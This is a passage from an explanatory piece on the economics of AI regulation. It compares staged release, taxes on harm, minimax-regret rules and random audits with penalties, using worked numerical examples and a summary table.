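In a simplified version of their setup, there are two periods and 100 million potential users, each of whom would pay $1 per period to use the model. If the model is harmful, each user's activity does $4 of harm to others. The regulator thinks the model is equally likely to be safe or harmful, so it expects a net loss of $1 per user. A trial with m million users reveals the truth with probability √(m/100). If the trial shows that the model is safe, releasing it in the second period adds $100 million to welfare. If the trial reveals nothing, the model stays off the market.

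The expected gain from a trial, in millions of dollars, is

−m + 50√(m/100)

The expected gain is highest, at $6.25 million, when 6.25 million people take part in the trial, which then has a 25% chance of revealing the truth. Without a rule, a developer that ignored the harm to others would release the model to everyone in both periods, at an expected loss of $200 million.

### Why taxes on harm do not work as well

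A regulator could instead tax the developer for the harm and let it choose the size of the trial. The table shows what developers with different beliefs would choose.

| Developer's estimate that the model is safe | Users with a tax on realised harm | Users with a tax on expected harm | Users with a limit on the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6.25 million | 6.25 million | 6.25 million |
| 60% | 25 million | 9 million | 6.25 million |
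| 80% | 100 million | 16 million | 6.25 million |

Under a tax on realised harm, the developer pays $4 per user if the model turns out to be harmful. A developer that is 80% sure its model is safe expects to pay 80 cents per user and keep the other 20 cents of the price, so it releases the model to everyone at once.

With a tax on expected harm, the regulator uses its own estimate and charges $2 per user during the trial, whatever the outcome. In the second period, it sets the tax based on the trial's results. No developer can now expect to make money from the trial itself. But an optimistic developer overestimates the chance that the trial will clear its model for full release, so it still chooses too large a trial.

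The regulator could correct for this by charging optimistic developers more. To get a trial of the right size, it would have to charge $2.60 per user if the developer is 80% sure that its model is safe, and $2 if the developer shares the regulator's view. It can't just ask developers what they believe, because they would pretend to be pessimistic to reduce their tax.

A limit on the number of users avoids this problem. Every developer in the model wants a trial at least as large as the regulator does, so they all choose the maximum allowed, and the regulator does not need to know their beliefs. Guerreiro and colleagues find that the limit also works when developers could not pay for all the harm, because it restricts use of the product instead of relying on payments. A tax on realised harm fails in that case, even if developers and society agree about the risk.

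### What staged release assumes

In Guerreiro and colleagues' model, the developer's private information is how optimistic it is, and welfare depends on society's estimate of the risk. The developer knows nothing about the danger that would change the regulator's mind, and everyone sees the results of the trial. But a developer that did know its system was dangerous could choose tasks or users unlikely to reveal the danger. If the regulator took the results at face value, the trial could give false assurance, as a weak evaluation can.

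The regulator's estimate also has to be reasonably accurate. In the example, suppose the regulator thinks half of all models are safe when 90% actually are. Staged release then produces an expected gain of about $26 million, compared with $120 million without a rule. Staged release is worse than no rule if more than 77.5% of models are safe.

The model also assumes that the regulator can reverse the first release and that a withdrawn system does no further harm. This is reasonable for a system that runs only on the developer's own computers, but not for one that anyone can download, because nobody can recall the copies. Suppose someone might steal the trial version in the example, and everyone would then use it in the second period whether or not it was safe. If the chance of theft is above about 5.6%, the trial is worse than keeping the system off the market.

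In an earlier version of the paper, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) reach a weaker conclusion. In that version, the developer also chooses how innovative its system is, and more innovative systems are more uncertain. Testing and approval do not guarantee the best outcome there, because developers may choose the wrong level of innovation. The 2025 version starts with a system that already exists, so this problem does not arise.

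Financial regulators already use similar policies. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority set up a "regulatory sandbox" in 2015 so that firms could try new financial products on limited groups of customers. Guerreiro and colleagues report that more than 50 financial regulators have since adopted the approach. This shows that staged release is practical, but not that it raises welfare. To use staged release for AI, a regulator would need the power to limit a first release.

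### Limiting the worst mistake

Staged release still requires the regulator to estimate how likely the danger is. Guo and Shmaya's approach in *Robust Monopoly Regulation* needs no such estimate. It minimizes the largest possible *regret*, their term for the shortfall from the full-information result.

For a monopolist, regret has two parts:

Regret = lost surplus + (1 − α) × profit

Suppose the regulator knows only that no buyer values the product at more than $100, and considers a price cap of k dollars. If the firm has no costs and every buyer values the product at $100, the firm charges k and keeps it all as profit. Regret is then (1 − α)k per buyer. But if the firm has a fixed cost of k per buyer, it may close, which wastes 100 − k. A higher cap makes the first regret larger and the second smaller, so the largest regret is smallest when the two are equal. This gives

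k = 100/(2 − α)

If the regulator counts only consumer surplus, the cap is $50 and regret never exceeds $50 per buyer, whereas it could reach $100 without regulation. At α = 1/2, the cap is about $67. When the regulator gives some weight to profit, Guo and Shmaya combine the cap with a limited subsidy, so that the firm also serves buyers who would pay less. Without a limit, such subsidies can grow too large. Spain guaranteed solar producers a price above the market rate, and investment surged. The cost reached as much as $26.4 billion, and Spain suspended the scheme after taxpayers objected.

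A rule that limits the largest regret can still lower expected welfare. Suppose every buyer values the product at $100 and α is 1/2. For a firm with no costs, the $67 cap raises weighted welfare from $50 to about $67 per buyer. A firm with a fixed cost of $70 per buyer would add $15 per buyer without regulation, but it closes under the cap. If more than about 53% of firms have the higher cost, the cap lowers average welfare. A regulator who has no idea how common each type is can't rule this out.

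Guo and Shmaya's model leaves out external harm, but a regulator could apply the same test to a dangerous product. Suppose that giving all potential users access to an AI model adds 10 to welfare if the model is safe and subtracts 40 if it is dangerous, and that both effects are proportional to the share of users who get access. If the regulator allows a share x, its regret is 10(1 − x) for a safe model and 40x for a dangerous one. The two are equal when a fifth of users get access, which limits regret to 8.

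The method would give the same answer if only one model in a hundred were dangerous, even though full release would then add 9.5 to welfare on average and release to a fifth of users would add only 1.9. The answer depends heavily on the worst harm the regulator considers possible. If that is 4,000 instead of 40, the method would limit access to one user in 400. It therefore replaces a dispute about how likely a catastrophe is with one about how bad it could be. It seems most useful when experts can agree on a limit to the harm but not on its probability.

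### Random audits and penalties

If a firm's report is verifiable, the regulator can check a random sample of reports and punish false ones. A firm that cares only about its expected profit will report honestly if

pF > G

G is what the firm gains by misreporting, p is the probability that the regulator detects the false report, and F is everything the firm loses if that happens, including fines and lost sales.

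Suppose hiding a bad test result would earn a developer $20 million. The regulator audits one developer in four, and an audit finds 40% of hidden results, so the chance of detection is 10%. To deter the developer, the penalty has to exceed $200 million. At that detection rate, the $1 million maximum fine for a first violation in New York and Illinois would deter only developers who expected to gain less than $100,000.

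If the regulator audited everyone, the chance of detection would rise to 40% and the necessary penalty would fall to $50 million. A developer with less than $50 million to lose would still have a reason to cheat. Audits have the same limit as liability, since a firm cannot pay more than it has. However, the gain from hiding a bad result is often much smaller than the harm from an accident, so a penalty too small to cover the harm may still be enough to make the firm report honestly.

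A regulator can save money by auditing less often and imposing heavier penalties, but auditors make mistakes. Suppose they wrongly accuse 1% of the honest developers they audit. With audits of one developer in four and a penalty of $200 million, an honest developer expects to lose $500,000. With audits of one in twenty and a penalty of $1 billion, the expected loss is the same, but the penalty falls on one honest developer in 2,000 instead of one in 400. A $1 billion penalty could bankrupt a developer that had done nothing wrong, and the risk might keep others out of the market. More accurate audits are a better solution because they allow smaller penalties.

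The regulator also has to keep auditing even when it finds nothing. If penalties deter every developer, audits uncover no false reports and look like a waste of money. But if developers expect the regulator to stop, they have a reason to cheat again. The auditors need checking too, as the Gujarat experiment showed.

Audits with penalties deter lies about what a developer has found but, like a disclosure duty, they can discourage it from testing at all.

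The table compares the five designs.

| Design | Information needed | Enforcement needed | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Menu of two tracks | How often auditors recognise danger, and how much harm it does | Competent auditors, and courts that can collect damages | Developers do not know their own type or cannot pay for the harm |
| Liability | Nothing about individual firms beforehand, but the cause and size of the harm afterwards | Victims who sue, and courts that can collect damages | The harm exceeds the firm's assets |
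| Staged release | The likely benefit and harm, and how much a trial would reveal | Power to limit a release and order a withdrawal | Nobody can reverse the release, or the regulator is too pessimistic |
| Smallest worst-case regret | An upper limit on buyers' values or on the harm | Power to cap prices, pay subsidies or restrict access | The rule guards against a rare case and lowers welfare on average |
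| Random audits with penalties | The gain from misreporting, and how often audits detect it | Honest auditors with full access, and large penalties | Firms avoid testing or have too little to lose |
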